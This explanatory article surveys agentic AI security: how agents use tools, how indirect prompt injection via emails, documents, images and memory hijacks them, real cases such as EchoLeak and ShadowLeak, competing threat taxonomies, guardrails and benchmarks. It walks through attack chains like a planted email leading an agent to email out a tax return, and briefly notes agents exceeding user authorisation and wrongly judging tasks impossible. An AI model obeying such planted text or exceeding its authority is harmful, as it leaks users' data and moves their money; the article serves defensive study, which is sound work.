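# Surveys of agentic AI security: how they classify threats and enforcement

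## What an AI agent is and where an attacker can reach it

An AI agent combines a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with ordinary software that lets the model plan, keep memory and use tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment system. Agents already write software, browse the web and handle correspondence. This work involves reading a lot of text that their users did not write, and a stranger can plant an instruction in that text. If the agent follows the instruction, it can use its tools to forward a tax return or empty an account. Since 2024, a growing number of researchers in agent security have written surveys that try to organise these attacks and the defences against them.

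### The loop

The software developer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settled on a short one, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists an agent's parts as a model, tools and written instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds memory and separates retrieval tools, which fetch information, from execution tools, which change something outside the agent.

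One example of an AI agent is an assistant that manages a person's email. It can search and read her mailbox, send messages in her name and transfer money from her bank account. She asks it to pay this month's electricity bill and send the receipt to her accountant.

The software around the model, which developers call the harness, first combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request into one long text. The model continues this text with a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a particular function with given arguments. Here the first call is a mailbox search for "electricity". The harness, not the model, runs the search and appends the result to the text. The model then calls for one of the messages found to be opened, and the harness adds the body of the bill to the text. Next the model requests a transfer, with an amount and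 an account number copied from the bill. After the harness adds the bank's confirmation, the model requests an email to the accountant. When the task is finished, the model writes a reply to the user and the loop stops.

In a simple agent, the same model plans the steps and carries them out. Larger systems, as Kim and colleagues describe them, use one model to plan and others to carry out individual steps, and may combine several agents.

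The accumulating text is the agent's short-term memory. For longer-term memory, Willison suggests extra tools that let the model save notes and look them up later. The email assistant might save the electricity company's account number so that it doesn't have to search for the bill next month. That note then enters the text of a session that starts weeks after the original message arrived.

### Why a chatbot is easier to secure

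A plain chatbot only answers. Kim and colleagues place agents on seven scales of flexibility (trust in inputs, access to sensitive data, workflow, actions, memory, tools and user interface), and a simple chatbot is at the bottom of all seven. An attacker has one route through it, from the user's input to the model's output, and a bad answer does harm only when a person acts on it. The email assistant is near the top of most of these scales. Anyone who knows the user's address can send it text, it handles financial records, it chooses its own order of steps, and it can spend money. Kim and colleagues argue that each gain in flexibility widens the attack surface. Their argument rests more on the design of such systems than on measurements, but the example supports it reasonably well, because no email could directly cost the user money if the assistant had no transfer tool.

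The deeper difficulty is that a language model processes instructions and data as one body of text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older weakness in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program passes them to the database, which executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the form's contents in a separate slot, so the database engine never interprets them as a command. A language model has no such separate slot. It predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email.

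Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an instruction that its developer or user did not intend. When the text arrives in content that the agent reads, the injection is indirect, and many regard this form as the foremost security threat to agents, according to *The Devil is in the Context* (2026). Developers can mark which passages are data, and they can train models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles one. David C regards these measures as additions to a technology that does not itself distinguish instructions from data, and concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

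OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case very similar to the email assistant, involving the company's browser agent. A model that OpenAI had trained to search for attacks on the agent came up with an email, planted in the user's inbox, with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the instructions as legitimate, and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply. This happened in OpenAI's own testing, and the company used the result to retrain the agent. Products in use have had comparable flaws. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites EchoLeak, a mid-2025 weakness in Microsoft Copilot through which an email could make the assistant send out sensitive data without any action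 by the user.

### Where outside text enters and where a check can sit

For the email assistant, the points of entry and the possible points of checking are these:

| Stage | Text that enters | Who besides the user may have written it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Developer's instructions, tool descriptions, the request | Makers of third-party tools; the source of anything the user pastes in | Scan before the model reads |
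| Tool call | None | Nobody | Comparison with a policy, or a question to the user, before the tool runs |
| Tool result | Emails, attachments, the reference lines of payments | Anyone who can write to the user or send her money | Scan before the model reads |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | Anyone whose text shaped those notes | Scan on saving and on recall |
| Reply | None | Nobody | Scan before the reply reaches the user |

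Tool results give attackers the most ways to reach an agent. OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages as places where its browser agent may encounter hostile text. An attacker who plants text there needs no access to the agent. Kim and colleagues call this attacker the external adversary, who can only alter things that the agent may later read, and they consider the threat both the most constrained and highly realistic. A user-level adversary can put text into the request itself, and an internal adversary, who needs far more access, can tamper with the model or its memory. Attackers may also use tool descriptions, which are easy to overlook. A third party may have written them, and they enter the text the model reads before the user has asked for anything.

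Some attacks contain no instructions for the assistant. Kim and colleagues separately list the injection of malicious data, such as false values for a payment. For example, if a user asks the assistant to pay a forged electricity bill with the attacker's account number on it, the assistant sends the money to the attacker. A scanner that looks for planted instructions would not detect the forgery.

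An agent's memory can let an attack take effect well after the hostile content arrives. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, follow attacks through a life cycle in which hostile content may be inserted in one component and activated in another, sometimes far apart. Suppose a message in March persuades the assistant to note a "new account number" for the electricity company. In April the user asks the assistant to pay the bill, and it consults its note. A check that inspects only April's emails would miss the attack because the hostile message arrived in March.

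A guardrail is any component outside the agent's model that inspects text or actions and can block or change them. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Guardrails and human review*, describes three kinds: input guardrails on the user's request, tool guardrails around a tool call and its result, and output guardrails on the final answer. An input guardrail examines what the user typed, so it doesn't check an email that the assistant opens four steps later. An output guardrail can hold back a reply, but by then the transfer has gone through. The documentation therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

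The same documentation describes pausing for a person to approve or reject a sensitive action. People tire of reviewing these requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the company's coding agent, reports that users accept 93% of them. Anthropic's alternative uses two automatic checks. The first scans tool results before they enter the agent's context and adds a warning to anything suspicious. The second evaluates risky actions before they run. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so text planted in a web page or file cannot reach it directly.

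That second check applies a policy, an explicit statement of what actions an agent may take, on what data and under what conditions. Anthropic's default policy has more than twenty blocking rules, including ones against mass deletion of stored data and against sending internal data outside. A one-line policy for the email assistant might allow transfers only to payees the user has saved and require her confirmation for any above £200.

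### How testers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test bed for measuring it, with simulated office, messaging, travel and banking environments. It pairs 97 user tasks with a set of attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to a given account, to make 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the hostile text sits within otherwise realistic content, where outside text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. After the agent runs, a fixed program checks the simulated environment to see whether the email was sent or the money was moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because hostile text that fools the agent might also fool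 the judge.

In 2024, the attacks in *AgentDojo* succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate detector reduced that to 8%. Those models have since been replaced, so the figures are out of date, but the experiment also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker ones often accepted the planted instruction and then failed to carry it out. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that an agent is safe or only that it isn't capable enough to complete the attacker's task. *AgentDojo* also reports how many of the user's own tasks each agent completes.

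Two further measures describe the guardrail alone. The miss rate is the share of violations it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it stops. Anthropic reports a 17% miss rate for its action check on 52 real cases in which the coding agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. It reports a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls. These are the company's own figures, and with roughly nine misses in 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The agent in those cases was overeager and no attacker was involved, so the 17% does not directly measure resistance to planted instructions.

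A guardrail that misses fewer dangerous actions tends to block more harmless ones. Anthropic's check uses a quick filter, then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the review removed most of the false alarms but increased the misses. Neither rate directly measures how often attacks succeed, because a guardrail may miss a planted instruction that the model then ignores, or that a later check catches when the agent attempts the transfer.

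### The surveys

A survey in this field collects and classifies attacks and defences that others have published. An early one, *AI Agents Under Threat* (2024), appeared in June 2024 as a preprint, a manuscript released ahead of peer review. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists it as a 2025 article in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) traces the underlying research back to 2022. The survey by Chhabra and colleagues and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) appeared in October 2025, and more followed in 2026. Kim and colleagues, who reviewed 128 papers, call their survey the first systematic and comprehensive one, arguing that earlier surveys covered only parts of the system. Most of these surveys appear as preprints and draw on other preprints. They are better evidence of which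 attacks people have described than of which defences work. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) warns against confusing the range of known threats with the range that anyone has tested. Truong-Le and colleagues counted 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard in their 98 sources, of which only 278 had been assessed directly.

Chhabra and colleagues distinguish two kinds of design for keeping agents within limits. Governance-centric designs check an agent's actions and sequences of actions against an explicit policy inside the loop. Signal-centric designs scan inputs and outputs for signs of violation and block what they flag. In the email assistant, the rule that limits transfers to saved payees would be governance-centric, and a classifier that checks each incoming message for planted instructions would be signal-centric.

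## How the surveys sort threats to agents

A limit on transfers and a scanner for incoming mail stop different attacks, so anyone choosing between them needs some account of the threats. Four recent surveys classify threats to agents, and their schemes differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Chhabra and colleagues group threats by the kind of attack, while Kim and colleagues start from the access an attacker has. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attacks by the part of the system they exploit and how long they take to do harm. Heewon Baek and colleagues, in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, add the boundary that hostile content crosses to get in. Applying all four schemes to one incident shows the differences most clearly.

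### EchoLeak

Aim Security discovered EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper about the case, describes it in its subtitle as the first real-world prompt injection exploit in a production system to work without a click from the user.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks an attack on Copilot into four elements: an outsider could email an employee, Copilot had access to the organisation's content, its model followed instructions in text that it retrieved, and its output could cause a request to an outside server. In a controlled demonstration, Copilot retrieved data from beyond the malicious email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe.

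Microsoft gave the EchoLeak flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). According to both records, an attacker could cause the leak over the network with no privileges on the system. The attack worked on a real product, but Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known exploitation against customers.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of attacker

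Chhabra and colleagues use five groups:

- prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety training
- autonomous hacking and tool abuse
- attacks on systems of several agents and on the protocols that connect them
- risks from the agent's interface and environment
- concerns about governance and autonomy

They place each attack by its main distinguishing property, acknowledging that the groups overlap. They divide the first group most finely, sorting injections in six ways, including by whether someone planted the injection deliberately, whether it arrives as text, image or sound, and whether it spreads between agents. Some of the other groups include problems that aren't attacks. Much of the material on interfaces concerns ordinary errors by agents in WebArena, a web-browsing test in which GPT-4, under one set of instructions, judged 54.9% of feasible tasks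 impossible. An attacker might exploit such errors, but no attacker was present in that test.

EchoLeak belongs in the first group, as a deliberate, indirect injection by text. This classification shows a defender how the attacker got in, but it leaves out Copilot's access to company documents and the path by which data could leave. If either had been missing, the same email would have leaked nothing of value.

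Kim and colleagues classify attack vectors separately from the harm they cause, and group the six vectors by who can use them. An outsider can plant instructions in content that the agent reads, supply false data, or tamper with a tool or its description. Someone who can write to the agent's input can inject instructions directly. An insider can poison the model or the agent's memory.

These vectors lead to seven risks, which Kim and colleagues describe as a cascade. The first is that an agent has many interfaces it can't trust. The next three are weaknesses of the model that hostile content entering through those interfaces can exploit: the model may follow the wrong instructions, let data flow from any input to any output, or act on information it has invented. The last three are the resulting harms: leaks of private data, unauthorised actions or corrupted data, and exhausted resources.

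Kim and colleagues trace EchoLeak through this scheme from an untrusted interface, through unrestricted data flow in Copilot's retrieval system, to a leak of private data. Their account includes how the data gets out, which Chhabra and colleagues' label does not. But Kim and colleagues leave out the risk of following wrong instructions, even though they say every vector can trigger it and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists instruction following among the attack's elements. The omission matters in practice because a developer who sees EchoLeak as a data-flow problem would restrict where company data can go, while one who sees it as an instruction problem would scan the email or retrain the model.

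The links between vectors and harms have a similar gap. Kim and colleagues list four vectors that can lead to unauthorised actions but omit false data. Yet one of their examples of false data is an attacker-supplied value in a sensitive financial parameter. The forged electricity bill described earlier works this way and leads to a payment the user never intended.

### Layers, time and boundaries

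Chu objects to sorting by type of attack because a developer can't tell from the label where to put a defence. OWASP, a non-profit, publishes widely used lists of software security risks, and its Top 10 for applications built on language models has an entry for prompt injection. Chu finds three quite different attacks under that entry: false documents planted in a knowledge base, a malicious image that spreads from agent to agent, and a string of characters that a program has optimised to defeat a model's safety training. The first requires controls on what enters the knowledge base, which would do nothing about the third.

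Chu's alternative divides an agent system into seven layers:

| Layer | What it contains | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The trained model | Jailbreaks, hidden triggers in the model |
| Cognitive | Reasoning and plans | A false premise that redirects the plan |
| Memory | Stored notes and retrieved documents | Poisoned memories |
| Tool execution | Tool calls and their results | Indirect prompt injection, privilege escalation |
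| Coordination | Messages between agents | Collusion, spreading jailbreaks |
| Ecosystem | Third-party tools, packages and models | A malicious tool provider |
| Governance | Logs and oversight | Harm that nobody can trace to a cause |

A second axis is the time between when an attack is planted and when it causes harm. An instantaneous attack is planted and causes harm within a single call to the model. A session-persistent attack takes effect later in the same session. A cross-session attack stays in memory and takes effect in a future session, like the false account number that the email assistant saved in March and used in April. The fourth class is not bounded by sessions. It covers hidden triggers installed during training and gradual drift, in which an agent's behaviour worsens through biased experience without any single hostile input.

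Chu supports the layers with a formal claim, called defence non-transferability. Let *d* be a defence that reads only the contents of layer *i*, and let *a* be an attack whose payload exists only in a different layer *j*. Then

Pr[*d* detects or blocks *a*] = Pr[baseline],

where the baseline is the chance of detection without *d*. The proof is brief. The attack changes nothing in layer *i*, so the defence receives the same input whether or not an attack is under way, and its output cannot depend on the attack. A scanner that reads only incoming emails, for example, cannot detect a trigger hidden in the model's weights.

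The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from its assumptions. Many attacks on agents pass through several layers. A poisoned memory may begin as an email that a tool returns, and a scanner of tool results could catch it there. The theorem doesn't apply to such an attack, because the payload was never confined to memory. Chu acknowledges that dangerous attacks often span several layers, so the theorem is better read as a warning against relying on a single check than as an estimate of how often checks fail.

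Under Chu's definitions, EchoLeak would be an instantaneous attack on the tool execution layer, because the harmful text reached the model as retrieved content and took effect at once. This classification emphasizes the point where Copilot accepted an outsider's email as something to act on. But EchoLeak could also be placed in the memory layer, where Chu puts poisoned document collections, if Copilot's search over company content is regarded as a form of memory. The recommended defences differ between the two layers.

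Baek and colleagues avoid forcing such choices by describing each threat with four attributes, and a threat can have several values for any of them. The attributes are the part of the system affected, the boundary through which the threat enters or spreads, the security property it violates, and the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested it. The main boundaries are between an agent and a person, another agent, a tool or service, and the wider environment. The taxonomy has 32 families of threat.

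EchoLeak would fall under at least two of them. As an instruction attack, it affects reasoning and planning and violates the integrity of the agent's goal. As a leak of data from context, it affects memory and knowledge and violates confidentiality. The crossing from outside to inside, which a label such as "prompt injection" leaves implicit, now has its own entry. But Baek and colleagues state that their attributes don't indicate time order or causation, so a reader couldn't tell from the labels alone whether the hijacked instruction caused the leak or the leak exposed something that made the hijacking possible.

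None of the four schemes classifies threats by where the outgoing request starts, though this can determine whether anyone notices the theft. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, would receive much the same labels as EchoLeak. Researchers hid instructions in an email telling the agent to find sensitive data in the user's Gmail account and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the provider's side. A company that monitored its employees' browsers and computers might therefore have had no record of it. The flaw was reported in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. As with EchoLeak, there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

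### Where tool misuse and privilege escalation belong

The surveys classify prompt injection in fairly similar ways, but they differ on tool misuse and privilege escalation. Tool misuse is the harmful use of a tool that the agent is allowed to call. In privilege escalation, an agent acts with more authority than the user has or the task requires.

| Survey | Prompt injection | Tool misuse | Privilege escalation |
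|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra and colleagues | A group shared with jailbreaks | A group shared with autonomous hacking | No group of its own |
| Kim and colleagues | Two vectors, indirect and direct | Mostly within unauthorised actions or data leaks | Mostly within unauthorised actions |
| Chu | Tool execution layer | Tool execution layer, with no separate heading | Tool execution layer, as "capability creep" |
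| Baek and colleagues | Instruction hijacking; also environmental manipulation | Listed under privilege escalation, with related families for exploited tools | A family that includes unauthorised actions and tool abuse |

The heading "tool abuse" in Chhabra and colleagues' survey is misleading for anyone worried about the email assistant, because most of the research under it concerns agents that people use as hacking tools. In one experiment, an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known software vulnerabilities when it had their published descriptions. In another, agents broke into test websites. These agents do what their operators want and harm someone else, whereas an email assistant that forwards a tax return to a stranger harms its own user. The survey also cites ConAgents and ToolGen in this group, which are methods for helping agents use tools well.

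The same survey discusses privilege escalation in several places, so a reader who looked only at its five groups would miss it. The section on the survey's motivation describes overprivileged agents as a serious risk to organisations. The survey covers attackers who override intended privileges under impersonation in multi-agent systems, and it mentions escalation again as something that sandboxing, the isolation of a program from the rest of a computer, can prevent.

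Baek and colleagues do the opposite and make tool abuse one of two mechanisms in a family called "privilege/agency escalation". This blurs a distinction that developers need between misusing permissions and exceeding them, although an agent that uses a tool against its user's wishes has in some sense exceeded its authority. If a planted instruction makes the email assistant send £150 to an attacker who is among the user's saved payees, a check on permissions would allow it, because the user could make that payment herself and the assistant has permission to make payments. If the assistant instead used an administrator's password to read a colleague's mailbox, a check on permissions could stop it.

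Chu puts injection and escalation in one layer and argues that they have one cause: tool results enter the model's context without any mark of how far to trust them, although outside content deserves the least trust of any source. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and claims that it explains every documented attack at the layer. It explains EchoLeak and most indirect injection, but not everything Chu files there. The layer also includes GPT-4's exploitation of software vulnerabilities, in which the agent followed its operator's instructions and nobody had deceived it with a tool result. Elsewhere Chu claims only that it explains "nearly all" of the attacks, which is easier to defend.

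### From a way in to a harm

The categories conflict partly because they name different stages of the same attack. Prompt injection is how the attacker gets in. Tool misuse and privilege escalation can follow when the model acts on the injected text, and the harm, such as a leak or a lost payment, comes last. Kim and colleagues' cascade of risks follows roughly this order. In EchoLeak, the attacker got in through an email, and Copilot then misused its tools by retrieving company data and sending it out. This was also privilege escalation in the wider sense of the term, because none of the user's tasks required that data to leave the company.

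Each link can occur without the one before it. A forged bill can cause a harmful payment without any injected instruction, and a model can exceed its authority by mistake. An injection may fail because the model ignores it. The chain can loop when the result of a tool call or a saved note becomes the input to a later step. The chain describes gradual drift poorly because drift has no identifiable entry point.

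Separating the links also clarifies what an experiment has shown. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels of success for an attack. At the lowest, hostile content changes the model's response. At the next, it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action. At the highest, it causes an unauthorised or harmful change that testers can verify. Published success rates often mix these levels, so the same rate can mean different things in different tests. *AgentDojo*, described earlier, checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved in the simulated environment. One test of AiTM, an attack that intercepts messages between agents, counts altered answers to multiple-choice questions. MAMA counts how much invented personal information one agent can extract from another.

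The links also suggest where a defence could act. An email scanner checks messages as they arrive, while a rule limiting who can be paid acts later and can block a payment even if the model has accepted the hostile instruction.

### How the surveys chose their papers

The gaps a survey reports depend on where its authors looked. Kim and colleagues searched work from 2023 to October 2025, using general terms such as "agent security", risks from OWASP's list, names of components, and ideas from traditional security such as access control. They gave priority to leading security and machine learning conferences, but also included influential preprints, industry papers and vulnerability records. Of the 128 papers they covered, 51 present attacks and 60 present defences. Chhabra and colleagues' outline of their survey has no section on how they searched for papers, so their emphasis is weak evidence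 about the state of the field.

Chu gives the most detail on how papers were selected. Searches of four databases, covering January 2021 to April 2026, returned 1,634 records. Removing duplicates left 1,121, screening titles and abstracts left 313, and reading the full texts left 116. Chu required preprints from before 2025 to have at least 20 citations but relaxed this rule for newer papers, admitting 26 with fewer citations because they addressed areas with three or fewer papers. This exception biases the sample against Chu's main conclusion, because it adds papers in areas where Chu reports a shortage.

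The sorting itself is less reliable. Chu assigned the papers to layers and time classes without a second person checking the assignments, and does not claim that any count is accurate to better than plus or minus one, which is a large margin for a cell that contains one paper.

Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies from 2022 to 2026. They ran a general search and separate searches for newer subjects, including memory poisoning, multi-agent attacks and the tool supply chain. They excluded attacks on plain language models unless the attack used or affected something specific to agents. For a closer analysis of the experimental evidence, they kept only 22 studies, all of which had released some code, data or other material. They caution that gaps in this subset may not be gaps in the field.

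### What researchers have studied

Chu's counts give the clearest picture of the imbalance. Some of the 116 papers belong in more than one place, which makes 144 assignments in all:

| Layer | Instantaneous | Same session | Across sessions | Drift or hidden trigger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| Cognitive | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 25 |
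| Tool execution | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Coordination | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| Ecosystem | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Governance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 63 | 42 | 21 | 18 | 144 |

Almost three-quarters of the assignments concern attacks that finish within one session. The six cells for slow attacks on the top three layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance) make up about a fifth of the grid but hold only nine assignments, or 6.3%. Two of those nine are papers on model training that Chu also counted in the cognitive layer, so there is even less work dedicated to these attacks.

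An error of one or two papers would not remove an imbalance this large, but it is less clear how far the imbalance applies to agents. The foundation layer's count is high partly because of what Chu included, such as jailbreak research that doesn't involve tools. HarmBench, one of the survey's ten security tests, has no tool use. A stricter definition of agent research, like the one Baek and colleagues adopted, would lower the foundation layer's count.

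Chu also claims that the neglected cells contain the most severe threats, such as covert collusion between agents and long-term corruption of memory. Chu supports this with examples and by arguing that such attacks could go undetected for a long time, but doesn't measure severity for each cell. The worry is reasonable, but there is much better evidence that these cells are neglected than that their threats are the most severe.

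Defences follow a similar pattern. Chu finds seven cells in which no published defence claims to work, and counts documented attacks in three of them. The true number seems to be higher, because Chu leaves out another of the seven, the cell for hidden triggers in the foundation layer. That cell has six papers, and Chu describes several of them as demonstrations of such attacks.

Baek and colleagues examined a smaller set of 22 experimental studies and found a similar emphasis, with prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools the most common threats. Sixteen of the studies test a single agent, and only seven test a defence. The agreement with Chu is not fully independent, since both surveys draw on some of the same work, including *AgentDojo* and three other well-known security tests.

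The few multi-agent experiments suggest that results from one arrangement of agents don't carry over to another. Agents connected in a chain were particularly vulnerable when AiTM's attacker intercepted messages, but chains were generally among the safer arrangements when MAMA measured leaks of personal data. These findings are compatible because the attackers had different powers and the tests measured different harms, but they rule out any simple ranking of designs.

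Researchers have begun to give slow attacks some attention. Chu found that none of the ten security tests in the survey covered attacks across sessions, gradual drift or hidden triggers, and concluded that nobody could measure progress against them. Baek and colleagues describe AgentLAB, a newer test that was not among the ten. It has 644 attack cases in 28 environments, and its memory-poisoning attacks plant a false memory in one phase and exploit it in a later scenario. This weakens Chu's conclusion for attacks through memory. However, AgentLAB tests only single agents, so it doesn't measure how a poisoned memory spreads through a group of agents that share memory.

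## Prompt injection

EchoLeak and most of the other attacks described so far began with an injected instruction. Such attacks are possible because a language model has no enforced boundary between instructions it should follow and text it should treat only as data.

### Why a model follows a stranger's text

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent's sources of information by how much they can be trusted. The developer's instructions and the user's request are trusted, while tool results are untrusted. Retrieved documents and training data fall in between because most research treats them as safe, but some attacks use them.

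The separators between these inputs are only more text. A model learns in training to treat them as boundaries, but it can fail to do so on text unlike the training examples. Wang and colleagues describe the failure as a competition for attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it produces the next token. Hostile text that resembles an instruction can draw weight away from the developer's real instructions.

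A developer can't prevent prompt injection by telling the model to disregard everything in a tool result, because the email assistant needs the amount and the account number from the electricity bill. Agents also have to follow some instructions in outside text. A user might ask the assistant to do whatever her accountant requests in his last email, and coding agents routinely follow configuration files. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and find that existing defences and tests largely overlook them. The user's request determines which outside text the model should act on and which it should disregard.

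### From planted text to tool call

Suppose an attacker wants a copy of a user's tax return. He sends her an email that looks like a notice about electricity prices but contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to find the return and send it to him. The email sits in her mailbox for a week without effect.

Then she asks the assistant to pay her electricity bill. The model generates a tool call to search for "electricity", the harness returns the bill and the notice, and the model generates calls to open both. Its context now contains text by the developer, the user, the electricity company and the attacker. The model may carry on with the payment. If it instead treats the planted instruction as part of its task, it generates a call to search for the tax return. The call is well formed and the assistant has permission to search the mailbox, so the harness runs it. The next call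 emails the document to the attacker, which the assistant's ordinary permissions also allow. The model then pays the bill and correctly reports the payment.

The harness worked as designed throughout, running each call without any record of whose words had prompted it. Chhabra and colleagues regard this loose connection between the user's request and later tool calls as one difference between indirect injection and traditional jailbreaks.

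The attack could have failed if the search had missed the notice, the model had ignored the instruction, or a rule had stopped an attachment from going to an unknown address. The attacker loses very little from such failures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model in July 2026, notes that a single planted passage on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

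Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Using Microsoft's Bing chat and test applications, they showed that an attacker with no access to a chat could plant instructions in material that the model would later retrieve. They listed data theft and injections that spread by themselves among the likely consequences.

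### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types to the agent. In an indirect one, the attacker supplies something the agent reads, and the user is usually the victim.

To protect a customer-service agent from its own customers, a company can make them log in, limit their attempts and close the accounts of those who persist. These measures don't affect the sender of the electricity notice, who has no account with the assistant's maker and may need to send only one email. Direct injection matters less for the email assistant, as long as the assistant can do only what its user could do herself. It becomes serious when an agent has secrets or powers that its users lack.

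Wang and colleagues collected 37 attack papers up to October 2025. Of these, 17 address direct injection and 20 indirect, and most of the agent-specific work concerns the indirect form. They add a third route, the supply chain, in which the attacker places hostile text in a retrieval database or in training data. The defence has to start with what enters those collections, as it does in Chu's example of false documents in a knowledge base.

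### Can an injection be accidental?

Chhabra and colleagues also distinguish intentional from unintentional injection. Their examples of the unintentional kind are a badly worded request that overrides the developer's instructions and a long conversation that gradually changes how the agent behaves.

Calling these examples prompt injection obscures what went wrong, because neither contains an instruction from outside. The user was unclear, or the model lost track of its task. Scanning the user's email wouldn't help with an ambiguous request, but a clarifying question might. There is still a case for including them, since a rule against transfers to unknown payees stops a mistaken transfer as well as a malicious one, and the user would lose the same money either way.

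Another kind of accident fits the name better. Suppose a colleague forwards the user a checklist for junior staff that includes deleting last year's invoices. The assistant opens the email while looking for something else and deletes the user's invoices. The colleague meant no harm, but the model followed an instruction it found in data, as it did with the tax return.

Even here, deliberate attacks need separate treatment because the attacker chooses the input. If an agent misreads one ordinary email in 10,000, its user may never notice. But an attacker who finds wording that triggers the error can send it to every user, so the error rate on ordinary mail is a poor guide to the rate under attack. The forwarded checklist is worth studying alongside prompt injection because it involves the same weakness without an adversary. Ambiguous requests and drifting conversations are reliability problems,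 and including them in a security class makes the class harder to use.

### Images, sound and disguised text

Instructions can also arrive in images and sound. Chhabra and colleagues cite an attack by Aichberger and colleagues on agents that operate a computer from screenshots. A specially altered image patch in a screenshot could make the agent carry out harmful commands regardless of what the user had requested. CrossInject, an attack that coordinates an image with text, raised attack effectiveness by at least 30.1% across various tasks. The evidence on video is weaker because the survey infers the risk mainly from attacks on still images and on video models that aren't agents.

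A defender needs a suitable check on every input channel. A scanner that reads only the bodies of emails will miss an instruction in an attached photograph. Converting images to text first would recover any written words, but not a pattern that affects the model without using words. Text can also be disguised, such as in a language or encoding that the filter wasn't designed to handle. In 27 of the 37 papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the attack hides its content, so a person who inspects the message may see nothing wrong. A limit on money transfers avoids this problem because it applies to the payment, whichever channel the instruction came through.

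### Spreading and splitting

Some injections act once, for example by stealing a single set of records, while others persist or spread. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish recursive injection, which keeps affecting an agent's later interactions, from autonomous propagation, in which the hostile text moves between agents without any user's help. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes an injection by Lee and Tiwari that copies itself across connected agents like a computer virus. An email assistant that forwarded such a message to its user's contacts would expose their assistants to it, and the contacts would know the sender.

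A low success rate gives less protection against an attack that spreads itself. In a hypothetical case where each hijacked assistant forwards the message to 100 others and 2% of those follow the instruction, each hijacks two more on average and the attack grows. At 0.5%, each hijacks an average of only half an assistant, and the attack dies out. Defenders can reduce the spread by limiting and inspecting outgoing messages as well as incoming ones. Cleanup is also harder because copies may remain in saved notes and other people's mailboxes.

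An attacker can also split an instruction across several inputs that are each harmless alone. Chhabra and colleagues describe this attack on agents that screen job applications. When the agent summarises a résumé, it combines fragments scattered through the text, and it then rates the candidate well regardless of qualifications. A scanner that examines each passage separately would miss the attack. Scanning the combined text might catch it, but that text is longer and mostly harmless, which makes false alarms more likely.

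### A formal definition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define injection by the context in which an agent acts, because the same sentence can be an attack in one task and a proper instruction in another. For an action *a*, their definition of the indirect form uses the following:

- *I*(*a*), the inputs that acted as instructions leading to *a*
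- *L*(*x*), the sources from which an input *x* came
- *S*, the sources that the system has authenticated at that moment, such as the logged-in user
- *H*(*a*, *o*), which is 1 if *a* serves the objective *o* in the user's request, given the steps so far, and 0 if it doesn't

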